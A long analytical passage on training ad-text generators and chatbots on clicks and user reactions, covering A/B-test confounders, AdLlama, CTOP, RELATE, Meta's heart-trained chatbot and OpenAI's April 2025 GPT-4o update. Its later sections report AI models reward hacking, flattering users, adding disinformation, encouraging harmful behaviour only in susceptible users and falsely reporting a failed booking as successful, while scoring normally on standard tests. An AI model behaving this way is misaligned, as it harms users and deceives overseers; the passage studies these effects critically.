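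Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, could measure some of these hidden differences. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook and has trained a model to write advertisements from click results. The team examined 181,890 A/B tests, using basic facts such as age and gender and 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to describe each user. They divided each difference between the two audiences' averages by the standard deviation. Of these differences, 22% were above 0.20, the level the team counted as meaningful.

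Many of the advertisers had deliberately given their two versions different audiences or budgets, so this overstates the problem for a careful test. Burtch and colleagues then looked at tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bids for both versions. In these tests, 14.4% of the differences were still above 0.20 when the goal was to get people to act, for example by buying something, compared with 5.1% when the goal was to make people aware of a product. In three tests that also used single still images and showed them to each person about once, no difference was above 0.20. In 17 older tests with these settings, about 3% of the differences on the 72 hidden numbers were above 0.20.

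A developer can reduce divergent delivery by asking the platform to reach as many people as possible, choosing by hand where on the platform the versions appear, and keeping every other setting the same. Burtch and colleagues also recommend comparing the two audiences' age and gender with a t-test, and distrusting the result if any t-statistic is above 1.5. Audiences that pass this check may still differ in other ways.

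Meta intends its A/B tests to include the effect of its algorithm choosing who sees each advertisement. An advertiser wants to know which advertisement will do better on Facebook, where the algorithm will still choose the audience after the test. A preference label is supposed to record which text the same people like better, so there the choice of audience is a confounder.

### Novelty

A new version can win because it is new, then lose its advantage once people are used to it. Random assignment doesn't prevent this novelty effect, because regular visitors have seen the old version before and not the new one. Suppose that in a week-long test, a new layout for a recipe app leads by 0.6 percentage points on the first day, then by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and by 0.1 on each of the last three days. Its average lead is 0.26 points, but its lasting lead is probably closer to 0.1.

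A developer can look for this by plotting the lead day by day. But with 5,000 views per version each day, each daily lead has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so chance alone could produce this pattern. The developer can also compare new and returning visitors. Both layouts are new to first-time visitors, so a lead that appears only among returning visitors suggests a novelty effect.

Most people see a news headline only once, so the novelty of its style matters more than the novelty of the headline itself. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later stories had lower click-through rates than its early ones, and concluded that its headlines worked best when the style was new to readers. That is plausible, since other publishers copied the style. But stories were not randomly assigned to dates, and the site's layout changed over the same period. Its audience may have changed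 too. These changes could also explain the decline.

A general decline doesn't affect a comparison within one test, but an old label may no longer be correct if one style has lost its appeal faster than another. *TEA-Time* (2026) uses the archive as a case study for methods of carrying a test's result over to another date. The problem is greater for a developer who trains a model on the winners, because the model will keep producing the winning style, which may then stop seeming new.

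### Tests that shift traffic to the leader

During a test, many sites gradually send more visitors to the version that is ahead, so that fewer people see the weaker one. *LOLA* describes such a method for headlines, which combines a language model with the results as they arrive. This adaptive allocation can earn a site more clicks, but it makes the click totals misleading.

Suppose two headlines, A and B, are equally good, and 2% of the readers who see either one click on it in the morning and 1% in the evening. The site splits the morning's visitors equally between them, then shows A to 90% of the evening's visitors because A had a brief early lead.

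| | Views of A | Clicks on A | Views of B | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Evening | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 14,000 | 190 (1.36%) | 6,000 | 110 (1.83%) |

B looks clearly better only because a larger share of its views came in the morning. Comparing the headlines within each period removes the error. The developer can also divide each click by the probability that the site would show that visitor the headline they clicked. A then has 100/0.5 + 90/0.9 = 300 weighted clicks, and B has 100/0.5 + 10/0.1 = 300. Dividing by all 20,000 visitors gives both a rate of 1.5%. This second method works only if the site saved the probabilities.

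Weighting also corrects a less obvious bias, which makes measured rates in such tests too low on average. A version that has bad luck early on gets few further views, so its measured rate has little chance to recover, while a version that has good luck gets more views and its measured rate drifts back towards the true rate. Even with weighting, the estimate for a version with few views remains very noisy. If the site can keep 10% of its visitors on an equal split throughout, the developer can take labels from that group alone.

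### Deciding whether a result can become a label

1. **Check what differed.** The two versions should have had the same article, image and position, and should have run in the same test at the same time. If the image also changed, the label belongs to the package and not to the text.
2. **Find out who chose the audience.** If a platform's algorithm did, use the result only if every setting was the same for both versions and the audiences' age and gender match.
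3. **Compare the group sizes with the planned split.** If they are more than three standard deviations away from it, discard the test. Among thousands of sound tests, this rule will wrongly discard only about 0.3%.
4. **Check whether the split changed during the test.** If it did, compare the versions within each period or weight the clicks by the saved probabilities.
5. **Find out how the test ended.** If someone watched the results and stopped when one version was ahead, require a larger lead than usual.
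6. **Recalculate the difference from the views and clicks.** Allow for the number of versions, and shrink the rates if the numbers of views are unequal. For a test set, keep only significant differences. For training, closer results are acceptable if each label has a probability attached.
7. **Look at the lead over time.** If it faded during the test, use the later days or leave the result out.
8. **Compare the visitors with the target audience.** Clicks from people who followed a celebrity story in 2013 may say little about a newspaper's subscribers today.
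9. **Ask some readers what they thought after reading.** Take a sample of the winning headlines, and find out whether people who clicked were glad they had. If they often weren't, the label can still train a model to predict clicks, but the developer shouldn't use it as a record of what readers prefer.

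## Training a text generator on click results

A developer with enough click results can train a language model to write texts that draw clicks, not just to predict which of two texts will draw more. Advertising platforms have plenty of these results because they log the views and clicks of every advertisement they show.

The idea predates chatbots. *Clickbait?* (2019) introduced a generator trained by reinforcement learning to write sensational headlines, with heavily commented headlines as its examples of sensational writing. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 search-advertising system that first learned to imitate human-written advertisements and was then trained with rewards based on clicks. CREATER (2022) learned from texts that had been compared in A/B tests. According to *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), the neighbourhood network Nextdoor used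 a language model to write email subject lines and a reward model to choose among them.

### From past advertisements to a reward

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests rewrites of the ad text that Facebook advertisers type in. Advertisers can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions at once. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that Meta had trained to imitate good rewrites. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained an improved imitation model further on click results to produce AdLlama.

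1. **Collect past results.** Advertisers could already enter several texts of their own for one advertisement and let Facebook test them. The researchers took texts that had run with the same image, title and targeting. They kept those in English with 100 to 1,000 characters and at least 2,000 views.
2. **Make preference pairs.** In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate is the preferred one. This gave about 7 million pairs.
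3. **Train a reward model.** The researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss. They also tried predicting the click rate itself, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.
4. **Train the generator.** Reinforcement learning then makes AdLlama more likely to write texts that the reward model scores highly.

The last step maximises the average of

reward − β log [p(text) / p₀(text)] − α × length

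As in DPO, p and p₀ are the text's probabilities under the current and the original model, and β and α are constants. The middle term limits how far the model drifts from the original. A text loses 2.08β points if AdLlama has become eight times as likely to write it. The last term counteracts a tendency to write longer and longer texts.

Despite these limits, the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant as training kept raising the reward. The researchers attributed this to reward hacking. They chose an earlier version of the model using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human comparisons.

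Comparing texts within one advertisement removes many confounders, such as restaurants getting more clicks than estate agents, but it does not ensure that the same kinds of people saw both texts. Facebook's testing feature automatically searches for the best-performing text, so it does not simply split views at random. Divergent delivery can also give each text a different audience. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks directly to the text and describe no correction for either problem.

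Chance adds more errors. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and get 2,000 views each, the better one will get more clicks about 71% of the time. The reward model picked the test winner in about 57% of the pairs that were not in its training data. If the winner was the better text in 75% of those pairs, and the model's errors were unrelated to the test's errors, the model would pick the better text 64% of the time.

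### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran a test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned 17,217 of them to AdLlama and the other 17,632 to the imitation model AdLlama was based on. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations during the test, including texts they wrote themselves.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. This estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's past click rate and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, the rates were 3.44% and 3.04%, a relative difference of 13%. The standard error of the adjusted estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The interval is wide despite the hundreds of thousands of texts because Meta randomised advertisers, who differ greatly from one another. AdLlama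 probably increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The test measured the effect of giving advertisers the tool, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, but no more advertisements. Facebook favours the variations that do best, so a larger choice could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

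Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, which they describe as a stand-in for purchases and other outcomes advertisers want. They did not measure purchases, and such outcomes are rarer and therefore noisier. Their claim that advertisers got a substantially better return on their spending depends on the extra visitors being about as likely to buy as the others. No one asked readers which texts they preferred, or whether the advertisements had described the products fairly. A rise from 3.1% to 3.3% means two more clicks per thousand views, but it doesn't show what the 967 people who still didn't click thought of the new text.

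A later Meta project, *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), relied less on the reward model. It left the generator unchanged and used a model trained on past A/B tests to rank the generator's suggestions and prompt it for better ones. After people reviewed the suggestions, a live test compared 40 AI-refined texts with 10 written by people. The text the model ranked highest finished 43rd out of 50, but the best AI-refined text drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one.

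Six AI-refined texts beat every human one, but the test included four times as many AI-refined texts as human ones. If the two kinds had been equally good, AI-refined texts would still have taken the top six places about 24% of the time. The ranking model's top 30 included five of the six, and a random choice of 30 would include at least five about 22% of the time. The model had already helped to choose which texts entered the test, so this comparison may understate its contribution. Two further tests found gains of 46.7% and 36.2%, which suggests that trying many AI-refined texts helps, whether or not the ranking model contributed much.

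### Shop titles and search advertisements

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, a system that writes product titles for advertisements on Alibaba's shopping platform. The researchers first used DPO to train a generator on 50,000 pairs from live tests, but its titles beat human-written ones only 42.1% of the time. They blamed data from products with few views. Models trained on pairs from products with at most 100 views picked the winner in 52.3% of reliable test pairs, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with over 500 views.

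For the next version, the generator wrote five varied candidates per product by imitating five successful titles from other products. Chen and colleagues tested a million candidates and paired each one that beat the human-written title with the title it beat. They also ran a second, identical test at the same time. A pair counted twice as much in training if both tests agreed on the winner, and it also counted more if the winner's lead was larger.

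If two titles are equally good, the second test will still agree with the first about half the time, so about half of these uninformative pairs get the full weight. Another problem is that the preferred title is always machine-written and the rejected one is always human-written. The generator may therefore learn to avoid whatever is typical of human titles, such as keyword stuffing, whether or not shoppers dislike it.

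In a two-week test on a million other products, the new titles had a click-through rate 4.76% higher than the human-written ones. Ordinary DPO on the same data gained 3.48%, and titles from a model with no click training did 9.83% worse than the human-written ones. Across the platform's full traffic since late 2024, the gain has been 1.11% in clicks and 1.02% in revenue per thousand views. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the gain in clicks is less than a quarter of that in the two-week test. The new titles may have lost their novelty, or the full traffic may have included products and placements where titles matter less.

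RELATE, which the search company Baidu described in February 2026, trains a text generator mainly to raise the share of showings that lead to a click and then a conversion. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. Real conversions arrive too late and too rarely to score every attempt, so a separate model predicts this share for each text. The generator writes five texts for each search, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward also covers length, format, relevance, correctness, compliance with advertising rules, and variety. When a text contains a banned word or an overused phrase, the penalty applies to those words instead of the whole text.

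In a live test, RELATE increased the conversion share by 9.19% over an older model. Its immediate predecessor, trained to imitate texts that included some with many clicks, had increased it by 5.25% over the same model. RELATE therefore improved on its predecessor by about 3.7%. The researchers call the result statistically significant but give no confidence interval.

| System | Compared with | Result |
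|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | A model trained by imitation | 6.7% more clicks per view |
| CTOP | Human-written titles | 1.11% more clicks per view, 1.02% more revenue |
| RELATE | An older production model | 9.19% more conversions per view |

The different comparisons explain much of the spread. CTOP's gain looks smallest, but it is the only one measured against texts written by people.

### How a small advantage becomes a habit

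Headline generators trained on clicks tend to overuse whatever wording wins clicks. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) reported that ordinary DPO on Upworthy's tests made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. *From What Works to Why It Works*, which describes the same approach, reports, for example, that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

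A small advantage in reward can make a word much more common in generated headlines. DPO, like AdLlama's training, uses a constant β to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and drift, it multiplies the odds that a headline contains a word by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for including it. Raising the share of headlines with the word from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds by 110. With β at 0.1, that requires an extra reward of 0.47, enough to win 62% of comparisons between otherwise equal headlines. With β at 1, the same extra reward would raise the share only to 1.1%.

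The tests measured that advantage on a site where few headlines used the word, so they cannot show how readers would respond if nearly half the headlines used it.

### Accuracy under a simulated audience

Training for approval might also reward false claims. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different life stories, who chose between two messages at a time.

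The researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then looked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The models' instructions included a requirement to stay truthful.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
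|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description named no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

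The evidence is much stronger for some of these changes than for others. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more products in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two checks the rate was the same before and after training. The paper's summary sets this rise beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large and consistent to be chance. On the same task, Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience, but its disinformation fell.

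The results also depend on the simulated audience. Harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 combinations of model, training method and behaviour when the audience members had life stories, but in only 13 when they had just demographic details such as age and income. Populism and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences, while campaign disinformation did not change on average with the demographics-only audience. Some readers will object to counting populist language as a harm. El and Zou defend this by arguing that it oversimplifies issues and divides people.

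In a test with real people, participants judged the trained Llama's product descriptions more likely to lead to a purchase than the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The gain in appeal to the simulated audience therefore carried over to real people, at least for sales. The test didn't establish whether false claims contributed to that appeal. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications, which could make training on their feedback less harmful.

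### Safeguards and what they cost

A limit on drift controls only how far a generator moves from the original model. RELATE's quality rewards are meant to control the direction. Its researchers added the rewards one at a time and compared the generators after 150 training steps.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Relevance, correctness and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
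| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus relevance, correctness and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with penalties on individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the texts repetitive and less relevant or accurate. With all the safeguards, only about a quarter of the predicted increase remained. Most of the original increase must therefore have depended on texts that the other rewards discourage, and some may have come from errors in the model that predicted conversions. In a blind comparison of 300 pairs of texts, annotators preferred the final version's text in 49% of pairs and its predecessor's in 9%, and rated the rest equal.

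A developer can also add a second training goal to limit a specific side effect. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, had a language model score 13,508 *New York Times* articles for how engaging and how politically polarising they were, and checked about 1,000 of them against human ratings. More engaging articles tended to be more polarising. A generator trained by DPO to rewrite articles for engagement alone also made them more polarising. A generator trained both to increase engagement and to limit polarisation made articles more engaging without a significant rise in polarisation, mainly by changing features, such as provocative language, that affect polarisation more than engagement. Giving more weight to reducing polarisation lowered engagement somewhat. The study used engagement ratings rather than clicks, so the loss of engagement on a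 real news site is unknown.

Penalising clickbait directly requires a reliable way to recognise it. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) reports a clickbait scorer with an AUROC above 0.99. But the scorer was tested on neutral headlines and artificial versions rewritten with up to three known clickbait tactics. These are easier to tell apart than honest and exaggerated headlines on a real site.

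Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, instead have a language model suggest why some headlines do better, for example because they make readers curious or focus on a person. They check these explanations against the data and guide training with the useful ones. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, people preferred headlines from a model trained this way 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training on click results. The method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration without penalising either. Adding a direct penalty on clickbait did not improve all the measures at once.

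Finally, a person can approve each text before it runs. Advertisers do this in Meta's tool, and they know whether a claim about their product is true. But they also want clicks, so their approval protects readers only when they are willing to reject a misleading text that would get clicks.

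## Training a chatbot on users' reactions

Chatbot users mark replies with hearts and thumbs, and developers can train on these reactions much as advertising platforms train on clicks. A reaction usually comes after the user has read the text, unlike a click on a headline. But most replies get no reaction, and a user who does react may be responding to the whole conversation or may just be in a good mood.

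### Predicting hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more hearts and tested it on the public.

They first checked whether hearts were linked to lasting satisfaction. New users whose heart rate was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is weak support, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. If the rate means hearts per reply, raising it from 0.10% to 0.13% would increase the odds by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to return.

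The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier to predict which replies had a heart, using a million replies and up to ten turns of the conversation before each one. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of the million would have had a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10%. This inflates the classifier's probabilities, so a reply given a 50% chance of a heart really has a chance of about 0.9%. The order of the replies stays the same, which is what matters when choosing between them. A more serious problem is that every reply without a heart counts as a negative example, although many of those users may have been satisfied and some never use hearts.

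The classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, higher than the best forum predictors. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation rather than judging the reply. Hearts are more common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a classifier can score well by ranking a chat about loneliness above one about tax. That doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same prompt.

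Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to compare replies from separate ratings. They took pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset, deleted one reply from each pair at random, and trained a model on the remaining replies, each labelled good or bad. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than a model trained on the full pairs. But each prompt in that test was equally likely to keep its good reply or its bad one, so the topic could not affect the label, as it can when the labels come from hearts.

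Another check was more convincing. For ten versions of the chatbot, the researchers compared the classifier's average score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tried that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. Because every version answered the same prompts, the classifier's ability to recognise popular topics can't explain the result. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten to raise the score, and a model trained to do so may produce replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

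### The live test

Meta then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness score weighted at 0.7 and a safety score weighted at 0.3, both learned from hired annotators' comparisons. They differed in the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

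| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to prompts meant to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training the chatbot on hearts clearly led users to give more of them. The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, so the classifier predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size.

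Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. The differences here are 0.07 and 0.25 points. By the model's formula, annotators would prefer the higher-scoring of two replies 52% of the time at the smaller difference and 56% at the larger. By the annotators' standards, the aggressive version's replies were therefore only somewhat less helpful on average.

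The heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The classifier also tended to mark down refusals, including justified ones, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request.

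### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said "bye" after every message. Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. The chatbot's last message in such a conversation is often a farewell, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The user was probably thanking the chatbot for its earlier help, but the classifier associated the heart with the farewell. A chatbot trained on the classifier's scores then learned to say goodbye to users before they had finished.

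Most of the 28% increase in hearts must come from something other than the extra goodbyes, such as the warmer tone. The share of replies with goodbyes was about 2.1 percentage points higher in the aggressive version than in the baseline. Even if a goodbye was still twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, the extra ones would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2%.

Ending conversations early could also raise the rate of hearts, because the test measured hearts per prompt. Suppose 1,000 conversations of five replies each produce five hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot cuts each conversation to four replies and still gets five hearts, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase with no additional hearts. Han and colleagues report neither hearts per user nor the length of conversations, so it is unclear how much this contributed. Conversations probably did get somewhat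 shorter, since the chatbot asked half as many follow-up questions.

A smaller weight limited the problem: the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate version, although its use of "bye" nearly tripled. For future training, they suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. This rule should exclude farewells in the middle of a conversation but could still allow them at the end.

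### How certain the increases are

The paper's significance calculation assumes exactly a million prompts per version. At a heart rate of 0.1%, the baseline got about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. For events this rare, the standard error of the difference between two counts is approximately the square root of their sum:

moderate: 97 / √(1,000 + 1,097) = 2.1 standard errors, p = 0.034

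aggressive: 280 / √(1,000 + 1,280) = 5.9 standard errors, p = 0.000000004

The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one.

This treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one person may send dozens of prompts. Someone who likes giving hearts will give several, and chance may put more such people in one group than another. If k is the number of hearts from each user who gives any, clustering multiplies the variance of each count by

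average of k² / average of k

If nine in ten of these users give one heart and one in ten gives two, the variance grows by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or 1.18, which raises the moderate version's p-value from 0.034 to 0.051. The 9.7% increase is therefore not well established on its own. The 28% increase is much more secure, because it would stay significant unless the factor reached about 9, which would happen if everyone who gave any hearts gave nine. Comparing hearts per user instead of per prompt would settle whether the increases are significant.

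### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered the side effects of training on users' reactions after releasing a model to everyone, whereas Meta saw them in an experiment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

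In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the sycophancy.

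Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings can make a chatbot more flattering even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from the thumbs reward, while a flattering reply gets 0.8 and 0.7. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, 1.04 to 0.94. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10. OpenAI did not publish the weight it used or a test of the update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

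OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. It did well in the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the measures in that test, such as thumbs ratings, were close to the signal OpenAI had added in training, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass.

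Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company launched the update despite these impressions because its measurements were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

It then announced several changes to its release process:

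- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some models go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

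In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to revise the feedback itself, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That addresses the cause more directly than better checks, but OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

### How engagement affected the decision

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported some of what the company had left out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of the company's progress.

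The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly look for sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the team raised the problem informally, but the reporting suggests that the warning was more specific than "slightly off". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI found in a later review that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

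Test users liked a model that drew immediate complaints from the public. One possible reason is that the people who complained online were no more representative than the people who vote on Reddit. Another is that praise is pleasant at first but becomes irritating with repetition, similar to the novelty effect in click tests. OpenAI's first explanation fits the second reason, because the company admitted it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

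Returning to the previous version did not remove the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. The extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update therefore cannot fully explain the sycophancy.

Users' choices between two replies may also have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) say that a growing reliance on users' one-click feedback, including these choices, had helped make the model sycophantic. They report that ChatGPT offered users such choices millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on them showed little improvement in science or reasoning, and some employees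 warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, showing users an alternative reply doesn't prevent flattery.

Some people still preferred GPT-4o long after the novelty had worn off. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Some said its replacement did not understand them in the same way. Asking users again after several months might therefore not have revealed a problem, at least among those attached to the model.

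### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery. Simulated users, played mostly by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A second copy of Llama 3 acted as the chatbot. The researchers trained it on the ratings, collected new conversations and ratings, and repeated the process.

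In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. At first, the researchers had all users reward encouragement. The chatbot initially gave safe advice, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

They then made only some of the users susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users rewarded good advice, and their descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and advise the rest properly. It could also learn to do this from other differences between the groups, without descriptions that called users gullible.

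Average ratings would make such a chatbot look like an improvement. Suppose that encouragement raises approval among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90%, while approval among everyone else stays at 60%. Overall approval rises from 59.6% to 60.6%, so an A/B test would favour the new version. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would also miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on these tests as before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered its behaviour.

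Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot had to book trips with a tool that always failed, and it had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

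The main objection is that no real people took part, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore cannot show how common such users are or how clearly their messages would identify them. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters even if only a small minority gives this kind of feedback, and the targeting had hardly weakened when such users made up 2% of the total. According to the Times article, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while mental health professionals cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Neither group is the same as users who would reward harmful replies, so 2% is plausible but unconfirmed.

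A model trained on user feedback can target its replies to the person rating them, using what that person has revealed about themselves in the conversation. Hired raters would be harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for harmful conversations among 1.5 million that real users had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": conversations that could give a person false beliefs, replace the person's own moral judgement, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner.

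Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a person's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most cases, the chatbot confirmed something the user already believed rather than inventing a falsehood. For example, it agreed that relatives and government agencies were working together to follow the user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

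The researchers analysed a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

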